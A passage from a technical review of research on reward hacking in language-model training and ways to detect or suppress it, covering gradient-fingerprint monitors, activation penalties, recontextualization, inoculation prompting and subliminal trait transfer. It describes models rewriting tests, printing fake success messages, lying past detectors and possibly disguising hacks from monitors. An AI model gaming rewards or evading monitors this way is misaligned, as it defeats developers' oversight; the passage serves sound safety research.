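A control run weakens this result. When the author swapped the two starting directions, the deployed student still hacked only 22% of the time and solved 15% of the problems. Each evaluation used 32 prompts, so chance could easily explain the small differences from the earlier result, and most of the reduction in hacking may come from deleting half of what the student learned. LoRA adapters, which add low-rank changes to existing weight matrices, may also have been a poor choice. Ward and colleagues found that they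 separate behaviours less well than added neurons, and two LoRA adapters on the same matrix tend to receive similar gradients from any response that updates both.

### Gradient fingerprints

The gradient that a response would produce can help a monitor recognise hacks. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a method for detecting hacks that leave little trace in the written reasoning. For each response, GRIFT computes the parameter change that would make the student more likely to write it, but only for small adapters in the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most. A random projection compresses the result to 1,024 numbers, and rescaling this vector to length one gives the response's *fingerprint*.

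GRIFT then divides the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each and decides which cluster is mainly hacks. If $d_+$ and $d_-$ are a response's squared distances from the honest and hacking centres, its hacking score is

$$S=\frac{e^{-d_-}}{e^{-d_+}+e^{-d_-}}.$$

One test used the loophole from the previous section's trusted-direction experiment, in which each mathematics problem's ID number is its answer. The other two used coding problems with leaked answers and multiple-choice logic questions, where a student can guess correctly after bad reasoning. GRIFT's F-score was around 80% on code and logic. TRACE, the method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, checks how early in its reasoning the student can give the rewarded answer. It scored about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning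 scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. GRIFT used 32 inspected examples, while the other two methods needed none.

Detection got worse once more than 90% of the mathematics responses were hacks, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. The fingerprints are therefore most useful early in training. Even then, speed is an obstacle. Wang and colleagues report an average of 2.8 minutes per response, so scoring a batch of 256 responses one after another would take about 12 hours.

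They used GRIFT once, as a filter, to suppress hacking. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled new responses, kept those with correct final answers, and removed suspected hacks. They then fine-tuned the student on the rest. Accuracy in the table counts only answers that stay correct when the leaked hint is wrong.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
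| Clean run | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| No intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early, before filtering | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Stopped early, random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Stopped early, filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

Most of the improvement over the hacked run in mathematics came from stopping early. The GRIFT filter then closed about 37% of the remaining gap to the clean run in mathematics and about 22% in code. GRIFT's two-point lead over TRACE in mathematics is nine problems out of 440. On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.5% with GRIFT, to 50.4% with TRACE, and to 48.3% with random selection.

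The filter was far from perfect, since 12% of the mathematics responses it kept failed the check with a wrong hint. But the student could not adapt to it, because Wang and colleagues applied it only once. Using the scores to route gradients or change the reward at every step of reinforcement learning would be a harder test.

### The rebound of hacking

A monitor that only checks the start of training could miss a hack that fails at first and returns later. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found this pattern in two older models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, using LeetCode problems and the same `run_tests()` loophole as Wong and colleagues. From the first step, the student tried to rewrite the test in many responses. These rewrites usually failed because the student wrote real test cases that its own code couldn't pass. After about ten steps, it mostly went back to attempting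 the problems. After about 25 steps, it returned to rewriting the test, now with print statements that printed a success message without checking anything, and hacking became dominant. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

Wu and Tang suspected that the student returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. They also lowered the limit on how many correct solutions could contribute to each update from 50 to 10, and hacking returned sooner as the limit fell. These results agree with the earlier explanation of why hacks grow on hard puzzles. They also mean that a falling hack rate early in training is weak evidence that a student is safe.

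Their remedy, *Advantage Modification*, uses a direction in the student's activations as the monitor. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, such as closing support tickets with or without fixing the problem, and used 60 of the pairs to compute a "shortcut" direction. This direction followed the hack rate much more closely than similar directions for deception and for awareness of evaluation.

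Each response gets a score $s_i$ for how far its activations point along the shortcut direction, and $z_i$ is this score relative to the group's average, in standard deviations. (Wu and Tang describe taking the activations from the last token of the prompt. Those would be identical for every response to the same prompt and make every $z_i$ zero, so the code presumably reads the response.) They tested two penalties, both applied to responses with above-average scores before GRPO computes advantages:

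$$r_i'=r_i-\alpha\max(z_i,0)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i'=r_i\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)\ \text{ if } z_i>0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which lies between ½ and 1 for positive $z_i$. Unlike routing, both change the reward.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hack rate | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama-3.2-3B hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean run | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
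| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction blocked while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty, $\alpha=2$ | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplied penalty, $\alpha=2$ | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplied penalty recovered about three quarters of the lost solving ability for Phi-4-mini and two thirds for Llama-3.2-3B, but both students still hacked far more often than after a clean run.

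The formulas help explain why the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, matters so much. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. For a hack with $z_i=1$, subtracting the penalty at $\alpha=2$ leaves 1.5 points, still more than the failure earns. Multiplying by the penalty leaves 0.9 points at $\alpha=1$ but −1.6 at $\alpha=2$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 in the multiplied version reduced Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. At $\alpha=2$, a correct solution with a score even slightly above average also loses its whole reward. This had surprisingly little effect when the loophole was absent, with Phi-4-mini solving 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

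The blog post found that similar directions were poor classifiers on nearly the same task, although with a different student and different pairs. Both results could be right, because a penalty can work with a noisy score if hacks score higher on average, whereas routing depends more on classifying each sample correctly.

Because the score is relative to the group, some hacks score below average even in a group made up entirely of hacks. These hacks keep their full reward, so training favours hacks that the monitor scores as less like shortcuts. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. But they measured this in students trained without the penalty, which gained no reward by evading the monitor. The hacks that remained after training with the penalty may include some that the student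 had learned to disguise.

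## Using the same model under a different prompt as the teacher

A language model often behaves better when its prompt asks it to. A developer can therefore prompt a copy of the student not to exploit the task, then train the student to imitate that copy. This method doesn't require a separate teacher model or labelled examples of reward hacking.

### Context distillation

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without an instruction as it would behave with it. A suitable instruction comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), the source of the number game in the GRAFT experiments: "Do not modify the test.py file or change the verify_solution function." In the older form of the method, the copy writes responses with the instruction in its prompt, and the student imitates them with the instruction removed. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead trains the student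 on text it wrote itself. If $x$ is the task prompt, $c$ the instruction and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ a frozen copy of the student, a loss of this kind is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is on-policy distillation with a prompted copy of the student as the teacher, so it penalizes tokens that the instruction makes less likely. Where the instruction makes no difference, the student and teacher initially assign the same probabilities, so the teacher has little effect.

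The closest experiments with token-by-token scores are about shortening reasoning, not preventing hacking. In *CRISP* (2026), the teacher is the same model with an instruction to be concise, and the student learns to be concise without the instruction. A frozen teacher stops helping once the student has caught up, so *CRISP* periodically replaces it with a copy of the current student. This would be risky if the student were also trained on a hackable reward, because each new teacher would inherit any hacks the student had learned.

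A single instruction may also be too weak a signal. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that scores from a "light-thinking" prompt alone did not make responses efficient, but the difference between those scores and scores from a "heavy-thinking" prompt did. The equivalent for hacking would score each token by how much more likely it is under "do not hack" than under "please hack", which cancels any effect the two prompts share.

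### Recontextualization

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, combine a prompted copy with a flawed reward:

1. The student writes responses under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, such as "be honest to the user".
2. The proxy reward scores them as usual.
3. The training code swaps the prompt for a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", or simply removes the instruction.
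4. Training reinforces the high-scoring responses as if the student had written them under the new prompt.

Removing the instruction from the student's prompt gives context distillation with a reward. Replacing the instruction with a permissive prompt goes further, because the student learns to behave well even when the prompt invites it to misbehave.

Simple arithmetic shows why the contrast between prompts matters. Suppose we keep the best-scoring responses and train the student to imitate them. If a share $q$ of the kept responses are hacks, and the student hacks with probability $p'$ under the training prompt, one small training step changes the hack's logit under that prompt in proportion to $q-p'$. In this invented example, the student hacks 1% of the time when told not to, 10% with no instruction and 50% when told to. Selection by the proxy reward multiplies the odds of a hack by six.

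| Prompt for writing | Prompt for training | Hacks among kept responses | Push on the hack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | No instruction | 40% | +0.30 |
| Forbids hacks | Forbids hacks | 6% | +0.05 |
| Requests hacks | Requests hacks | 86% | +0.36 |
| Forbids hacks | No instruction | 6% | −0.04 |
| No instruction | Requests hacks | 40% | −0.10 |
| Forbids hacks | Requests hacks | 6% | −0.44 |
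| Requests hacks | No instruction | 86% | +0.76 |

Using one prompt throughout always strengthens the hack, and only a more permissive training prompt weakens it. Training directly changes the student's behaviour under the training prompt, so the deployed student benefits only if that change carries over to ordinary prompts.

Azarbal and colleagues found the same pattern. In their first experiment, users requested a piece of work and named an easily gamed criterion, such as the presence of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses per prompt and was then trained to imitate the one that scored best on the criterion. When the same prompt was used for writing and training, a judge's hack score (from 0 to 10) always rose. When the writing prompt forbade exploits and the training prompt encouraged them, the score fell to 0.34 points below the untrained model's, with response quality at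 about 9.2 out of 10. Unrelated training prompts did not help. General encouragement to overfit worked better than naming the exact cheat, so a developer may not need to know the loophole in detail.

In a coding experiment with the same model, each problem showed three tests, the first of which was wrong. The reward depended on how many tests passed, so the student could score highest by special-casing the wrong one. Ordinary training led to hacks in up to about 33% of answers. When the prompt forbade hacks while the model wrote its answers but encouraged them during training, about 11% of answers were hacks and more than 53% were correct. Some of the benefit appeared even without selecting answers by reward. This fits the arithmetic, since with 1% hacks among the training responses, the push in the strongest pairing would be −0.49.

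The third experiment rewarded an 8-billion-parameter student for quality and sycophancy. The student wrote its responses under an instruction to avoid sycophancy, then trained without that instruction. This method matched ordinary training on quality (about 8.7 out of 10) and reduced sycophancy. True reward was about 16.5, compared with 15.5 for ordinary training. The abstract of the published paper also reports that the method worked against students that overwrite their evaluation function, the hack in the LeetCode experiments.

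### The mismatch under GRPO

These experiments mostly trained the model to imitate selected responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes part of the benefit. On a puzzle where only hacks earn reward, the average push on the hack's logit is $p(1-p)$ before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, where $p$ is the probability of a hack under the writing prompt. This push does not depend on the training prompt. Forbidding hacks in the writing prompt cuts it from 0.09 to 0.01 in the example above, but cannot make it negative.

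The prompt swap also makes training *off-policy*, meaning that the student learns from responses drawn from a different distribution than the one it is updating. The textbook correction multiplies each token's advantage by

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\text{train}},y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{write}},y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the student that wrote the response. If a lie has probability 0.1 under "be honest" and 0.4 under "lie to the user", this counts each sampled lie four times. On average, the student would then learn as though it had written everything under the lying prompt. A full correction would therefore defeat the purpose of the method.

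GRPO applies only part of the correction, because it also clips. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update when its ratio exceeds a limit, commonly 1.2. The rewarded lie has a ratio of 4, so it contributes nothing. An honest token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 under the lying prompt has a ratio of 0.67, so it still contributes, at two thirds of its usual strength.

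In an experiment on deception, Azarbal and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a reward model built with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. Undetected lies scored higher than honest answers. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. Generating responses with the instruction "be honest" and then training on them without it lowered the rate by 1.7 points. A strong KL penalty also prevented the increase, but it limited the training reward more than this method did.

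They later found that their ratio often fell outside the clipping range, so many responses contributed nothing to the gradient. They got comparable results with random training prompts, and also when they artificially skewed the ratios in the same way. The deception experiment is therefore weak evidence that the prompts' meaning mattered. They now recommend a different ratio, such as one with both probabilities computed under the training prompt, which starts at 1 as in ordinary GRPO.

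They also tested a detector that caught 95% of lies. True reward here is the training reward, set to zero for deceptive answers.

| Training with the strong detector | Deception | Training reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before GRPO | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| No instruction, then "lie to the user" | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

With a sound reward there was little deception to prevent, and recontextualization kept only about four fifths of the gain in true reward. Azarbal and colleagues concede that ordinary training was better here. A developer often won't know whether the reward is sound, because flaws can go undetected.

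Recontextualization also makes the student worse at following instructions, because training on honest answers to a request for lies teaches it to ignore requests. In the experiment with the weaker detector, the student followed 68% of instructions on a standard benchmark before training, about 65% after ordinary training, and as few as 51% after recontextualization. The drop was smaller in the sycophancy experiment, at 2 to 3 points.

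### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* requests the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request at deployment. Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced it in the same month. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) focused on preserving useful skills, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) focused on preventing side effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has a version for reinforcement learning, in which the prompt asks the student to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and includes the explanation that this will help test the environments.

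Tan and colleagues suggest that the request works by making the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. The earlier formula illustrates this, since the push on the hack is $1-p'$ when the training data is all hacks. The push is 0.9 if the student would hack 10% of the time without a request, but only 0.05 if a request makes it hack 95% of the time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the student ties the behaviour to a cue that never appears in deployment.

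Recontextualization and inoculation therefore both let the prompt account for the hack, but recontextualization also generates the training data under a different prompt. Inoculation on fixed data has no better-behaved teacher, so the hacks stay in the training set. Requesting the hacks in the prompt only limits how much the model hacks under other prompts.

Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding answers that hard-coded the visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems after training than before, even when every training answer was a hack, apparently because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to hacking did much worse. Inoculation also reduced unwanted behaviour in sentiment analysis, sycophancy in arithmetic tasks, and toxicity in persuasive replies, and it did not significantly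 harm task performance on clean data.

The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. In the arithmetic task, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" greatly weakened the effect. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompts that most strongly elicit the behaviour before training. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This method failed for their main coding model, which had no instruction training and did not hack in response to any of the prompts. Preliminary runs also suggested that protection weakens with longer training.

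Tan and colleagues demonstrate this more cleanly. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also trained models on narrow bad behaviour, including reward hacks, which can make a model broadly malicious. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training largely prevented this broader change, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour, including the hacks, without the prompt.

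In reinforcement learning, the request also changes the training data, because the student hacks more often when asked to. By the $p(1-p)$ formula, raising the hack probability from 10% to 50% increases the average push from 0.09 to 0.25. Protection then depends on the hack staying tied to the request even as training reinforces the hack more strongly. Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised training. For reinforcement learning, they proposed having the student write its responses under the ordinary prompt and adding the request only for the update, which is a form of recontextualization.

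The evidence on keeping the request in place throughout training is mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked on nearly every attempt during training and almost never once the instruction was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, which proposes a regulariser as an alternative, inoculated students hacked 23% to 45% of the time on average, depending on the evaluation prompt, compared with 49.8% for an unprotected student under its training prompt. Results varied widely between runs. In the deception experiment, training on the lying prompt throughout gave lower true reward than recontextualization. Constant hacking during training also leaves few honest solutions to learn from, as with GRAFT.

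*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Wong and colleagues for the view that protection in reinforcement learning is only partial. It also mentions evidence that part of the benefit comes from training with any fixed prompt that is later removed. According to the same paper, Anthropic still used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, as described in its risk reports.

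### Self-distillation with feedback

The teacher's prompt can also contain information about the student's attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this in a method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). The student attempts a question, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message with the line that failed. The teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, which contains the question, the feedback and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that attempt as a correct solution. The teacher writes nothing. It only recomputes the probability of each token in the original attempt, now with hindsight. If $f$ is the added information, the loss for an attempt $y$ is

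$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\operatorname{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big).$$

The operator *stopgrad* treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, training could reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback. The gradient has the same form as in on-policy distillation, except that it covers every possible next token instead of only the sampled one. To stabilize training, Hübotter and colleagues replace KL with a symmetric divergence and make the teacher change slowly, for example by using a moving average of the student's parameters.

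On competitive programming, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. GRPO did better on some tasks, such as biology questions, where the same student scored 59.9% with GRPO and 56.8% with SDPO.

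None of these tests had a deliberate loophole. If one of a student's sixteen attempts rewrites the test and passes, SDPO's prompt would present that hack to the teacher as a correct solution. The teacher would then score the fifteen failed attempts with the hack in its prompt, and might favour tokens that lead towards it. GRPO would only make those failed attempts less likely. SDPO could therefore spread a hack faster, unless the teacher's prompt also forbade it.

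### How private information leaks

The teacher in SDPO is given information that the student will never have in deployment, and this can teach the student bad habits. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a teacher that was given reference solutions. The student began to write phrases such as "the reference solution says", although its prompt contained no such solution. Such phrases became more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

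Their explanation starts from what the student cannot know. Call the private information $Z$. The best a student can do without it is to match the teacher's average behaviour over all the values that $Z$ might take. With KL from teacher to student, the loss splits exactly:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}^*+I(Y_t;Z\mid X,Y_{<t}).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the student's distance from that average. The other term is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing $Z$ would help predict the teacher's next token, given the question and the text so far. Suppose a problem has two equally good methods, and the teacher always starts with the one in its reference solution. The best student chooses each method half the time, so training cannot reduce the loss at that token below $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

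The leftover loss is constant, so it does not affect the average gradient. But each update still pushes the student towards the method in one particular solution. Yang and colleagues argue that these pushes do not cancel perfectly, and that once the student is near the average, it gradually learns from them to guess the hidden solution from the question. *DemoPSD* (2026) applies the same analysis to SDPO.

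Adhinarta (2026), in *Good teachers don’t cheat*, attributes the problem to the teacher's lack of training. When training combines the reward with a KL penalty towards the original model, the best policy is the $\pi^*$ given earlier, and its formula contains no private information. A teacher trained to this optimum would therefore stop depending on the private information, even though that information made the optimum easier to reach. Ordinary self-distillation skips this training, so the teacher can repeat an answer from its prompt, and the student then learns to produce answers it cannot derive. Adhinarta suggests that this is probably why such methods are unstable, but the post reports no experiment.

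*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the teacher, rewarding it for success while keeping it close to the student. *PAST* (2026) shows why the teacher's success alone is not enough. Its student writes a string of $T$ random bits and succeeds only if all are equal, which happens with probability $2^{1-T}$. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished string and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student cannot predict the last bit from the earlier ones, so its best imitation of the teacher is still a coin flip at each position, and distillation leaves it unchanged.

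### A teacher told only "do not hack"

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) counts instructions such as a request for concision as private information. An instruction not to hack is also private, since the teacher sees it and the student does not. But if the instruction is the same for every problem, $Z$ has only one possible value, so the mutual information is zero, and so is the part of each update that depends on the value of $Z$. The student can in principle match the instructed teacher perfectly. This is an inference from the theorem, which Yang and colleagues developed for reference solutions.

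*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a survey by Robert and Qader (2026), supports the same conclusion with a different argument. It proposes that giving the teacher private information is safe when the student can reconstruct that information from what it sees in deployment. A fixed instruction meets this condition because the student can store its effect in its parameters. The survey also describes how a teacher that is given the answer stops hesitating and trains the student out of useful deliberation, which in one study lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17%. The instruction "Do not hack" doesn't reveal the answer, so it gives the teacher no such reason to stop deliberating.

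Adhinarta's argument applies to this teacher, but his remedy would be harmful, because here the private information is an instruction that the developer wants the student to absorb. Training the teacher on the proxy reward until it no longer depends on the instruction would remove the protection against hacking, since the optimal policy depends only on the reward and the original model. On a puzzle where only a hack earns reward, a teacher trained with a light KL penalty would hack even if its prompt firmly forbade hacking. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) uses a behavioural instruction as the private information and trains the instructed teacher for reward, so its method would carry this risk if the reward were hackable.

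Yang and colleagues' remedy has a similar problem. As in *When and Where to Trust the Teacher*, the reward sets the sign of each update and the teacher sets only its size. This prevents leaks, but the teacher cannot reverse the push towards a rewarded hack. *Le Critique* (2026) objects that self-distillation changes which policy is optimal. That is a drawback if the reward is sound, but changing the optimal policy is the reason to use a teacher when the reward can be hacked.

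The exemption covers only a fixed instruction. If the teacher's prompt says which of a problem's tests is wrong, or describes a loophole that the student cannot see, that information varies between problems and can leak just as a reference solution can. Even with a fixed instruction, the teacher may write "as instructed, I will leave the tests alone", and the student may learn to mention an instruction it was never given. The student would also learn any other change that the instruction causes in the teacher, such as giving up more readily on hard puzzles.

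## What the teacher must get right, and what happens when it does not

The methods described so far can only be as good as their teachers. They rely on four assumptions:

- The teacher does not hack, or does so very rarely.
- The teacher gives hacks a low probability even in text that the student has begun.
- The student cannot improve its scores from the teacher without getting better at the task.
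- When the teacher and student disagree, they disagree about the hack and not about something else, such as style.

Monitors have similar weaknesses, such as the blind spots that GRAFT tries to tolerate.

### A teacher that rarely hacks

*Countdown-Code* shows how much damage a teacher can do even if it hacks only occasionally. The teacher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, wrote solutions to the number game. It usually solved the puzzles, but when it couldn't, it sometimes changed the test without being asked to. The experimenters kept every solution that passed the test, which is a common way to clean training data. Hacks also passed, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

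The students imitated these solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, without a teacher. When eight models went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. After the imitation stage, two of the other six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hack rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. However, Llama3.1-8B almost never hacked, and the hack rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

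The students' hack rates were still close to zero after the imitation stage, so testing them then would have given no warning. Hacking appeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher also influenced which hack the students used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overwrote the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered hacking by itself changed the target number to one it could reach.

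In another experiment, *Countdown-Code* varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 solutions. Hacking started earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models whose hack rate had stayed below 20% in the main experiment, reached about 80% with all three shares. Its hack rate may have been lower in the main experiment because the data contained too few hacks.

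When the experimenters removed every hack before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never hacked during reinforcement learning. They could remove them all because the number game has an exact check for correct solutions. On most tasks, a developer would have to rely on an imperfect judge.

These students had no teacher during reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty toward the teacher, the earlier formula for the optimal student would apply. Suppose the teacher hacks an unsolvable puzzle 1.2% of the time. The optimal student then hacks it 99.6% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 3.2% of the time at $\beta=1$. The true figures would probably be higher, because 1.2% is the average across all kept solutions, and every hack was on a puzzle the teacher had failed to solve. A teacher's hack rate on tasks it cannot solve is therefore more informative than its overall rate.

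### Honest answers from a teacher told to hack

Even removing every hack from the training data may not be enough if the teacher's prompt encouraged hacking. One experiment used coding problems with a wrong test, like those in the previous section. The teacher, GPT-4o-mini, was told to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the wrong one, and it hacked 28% of the time. The experimenters sampled ten answers to each problem and used a judge model and manual checks to keep only honest ones. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples with the instruction removed, which is recontextualization in reverse.

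On new problems of the same kind, the student hacked significantly more often than before, even though none of its training answers was a hack. When the instruction stayed in the prompt during training, the hack rate fell.

The formula in the previous section predicts the opposite, because the push on the hack is negative if none of the training responses are hacks. But the formula treats a response as a single choice between hacking, solving and failing, and these responses also contained reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The student apparently learned to reason more about passing the tests, and this reasoning then led to hacks more often.

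The same 146 examples raised the hack rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Every model hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction left in. This suggests that the effect comes at least partly from the readable content of the reasoning, since a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini would be less likely to affect other models. The experimenters did not train a student on the code without the reasoning, which would have been a more direct test.

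This evidence about deliberate exploits comes from one small dataset. It suggests that checking a teacher's final answers is not enough, because a monitor that read only the code would have approved every training example.

### Traits that spread through unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers. Students trained on these numbers often came to favour the same animal. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

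It is unclear how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models and found that the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adapters, which limits how complex a change the adapters can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, this rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt.

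These results suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for a trait to spread. However, Cloud and colleagues found it most consistently in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on open-weight models.

Transfer through numbers usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because the link between a trait and certain numbers is an accident of a particular network's weights, so training on the numbers can produce the same trait only in a network with a similar internal structure. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a more drastic change, replacing every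 number with a random draw from the teacher's distribution of first numbers, still preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in models with 160 million parameters.

If shared weights make transfer easier, a prompted copy of the student is the kind of teacher most likely to pass on an unwanted trait. A teacher from another model family might be safer, although Liu and colleagues found that such a teacher can make distillation unstable. It also would not rule out transfer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes work in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language but not through numbers.

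Testing for the teacher's known faults may also miss what the student has learned. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different trait, sometimes more strongly than the original. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), teachers passed on capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates) that the base model did not have. Transfer was stronger for a capability the student already had, which may mean that subliminal learning amplifies existing behaviour. A small increase in an existing tendency could be enough to cause reward hacking, because the proxy reward would then reinforce that tendency.

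### Misalignment through scores alone

In these experiments, the student trained on text written by the teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) also tested on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the training text. They made misaligned teachers by training Llama-3.1-8B on harmful advice or harmful critiques about medicine or sports. The students started from the original, aligned model and trained on harmless prompts. A judge model measured how often the students' answers were coherent but misaligned.

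| Training method | After training on everyday requests | After training on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers gave them 83.3% of the time. On everyday requests, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than imitation did, even though its student never saw text written by the teacher. Mathematics prompts transferred much less misalignment despite providing more than six times as many samples per pass, perhaps because they leave little room for a coherent harmful answer.

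In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned responses before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the responses, but the student ended up as misaligned as it did without the filter. Misalignment also appeared when the text was harmless and came from another source. Llama students that matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on reference solutions to mathematics problems had a misalignment rate of 21.8%. The teacher's probabilities can therefore transmit a trait even when the text they score is clean.

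These experiments concern harmful advice, not reward hacking. They also used LoRA adapters, so they don't show whether the transfer would occur when all the weights are trained. But the students were most misaligned on the kind of task their teacher had been misaligned on, whatever the subject. By analogy, a teacher that had learned to hack coding tasks might pass the hacking on mainly to other coding tasks, where it would do the most damage. Askin and colleagues also cite work on production reward hacking in which removing the hacking episodes from the training data did not remove the misalignment that followed.

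The effect also works in reverse. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought misalignment close to its original level. This is encouraging for using an honest teacher against hacking. However, the students had gone through extensive safety training before they became misaligned, which may have made the change easy to reverse, and no proxy reward was reinforcing the bad behaviour during this training.

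### Hacks in text that the student began

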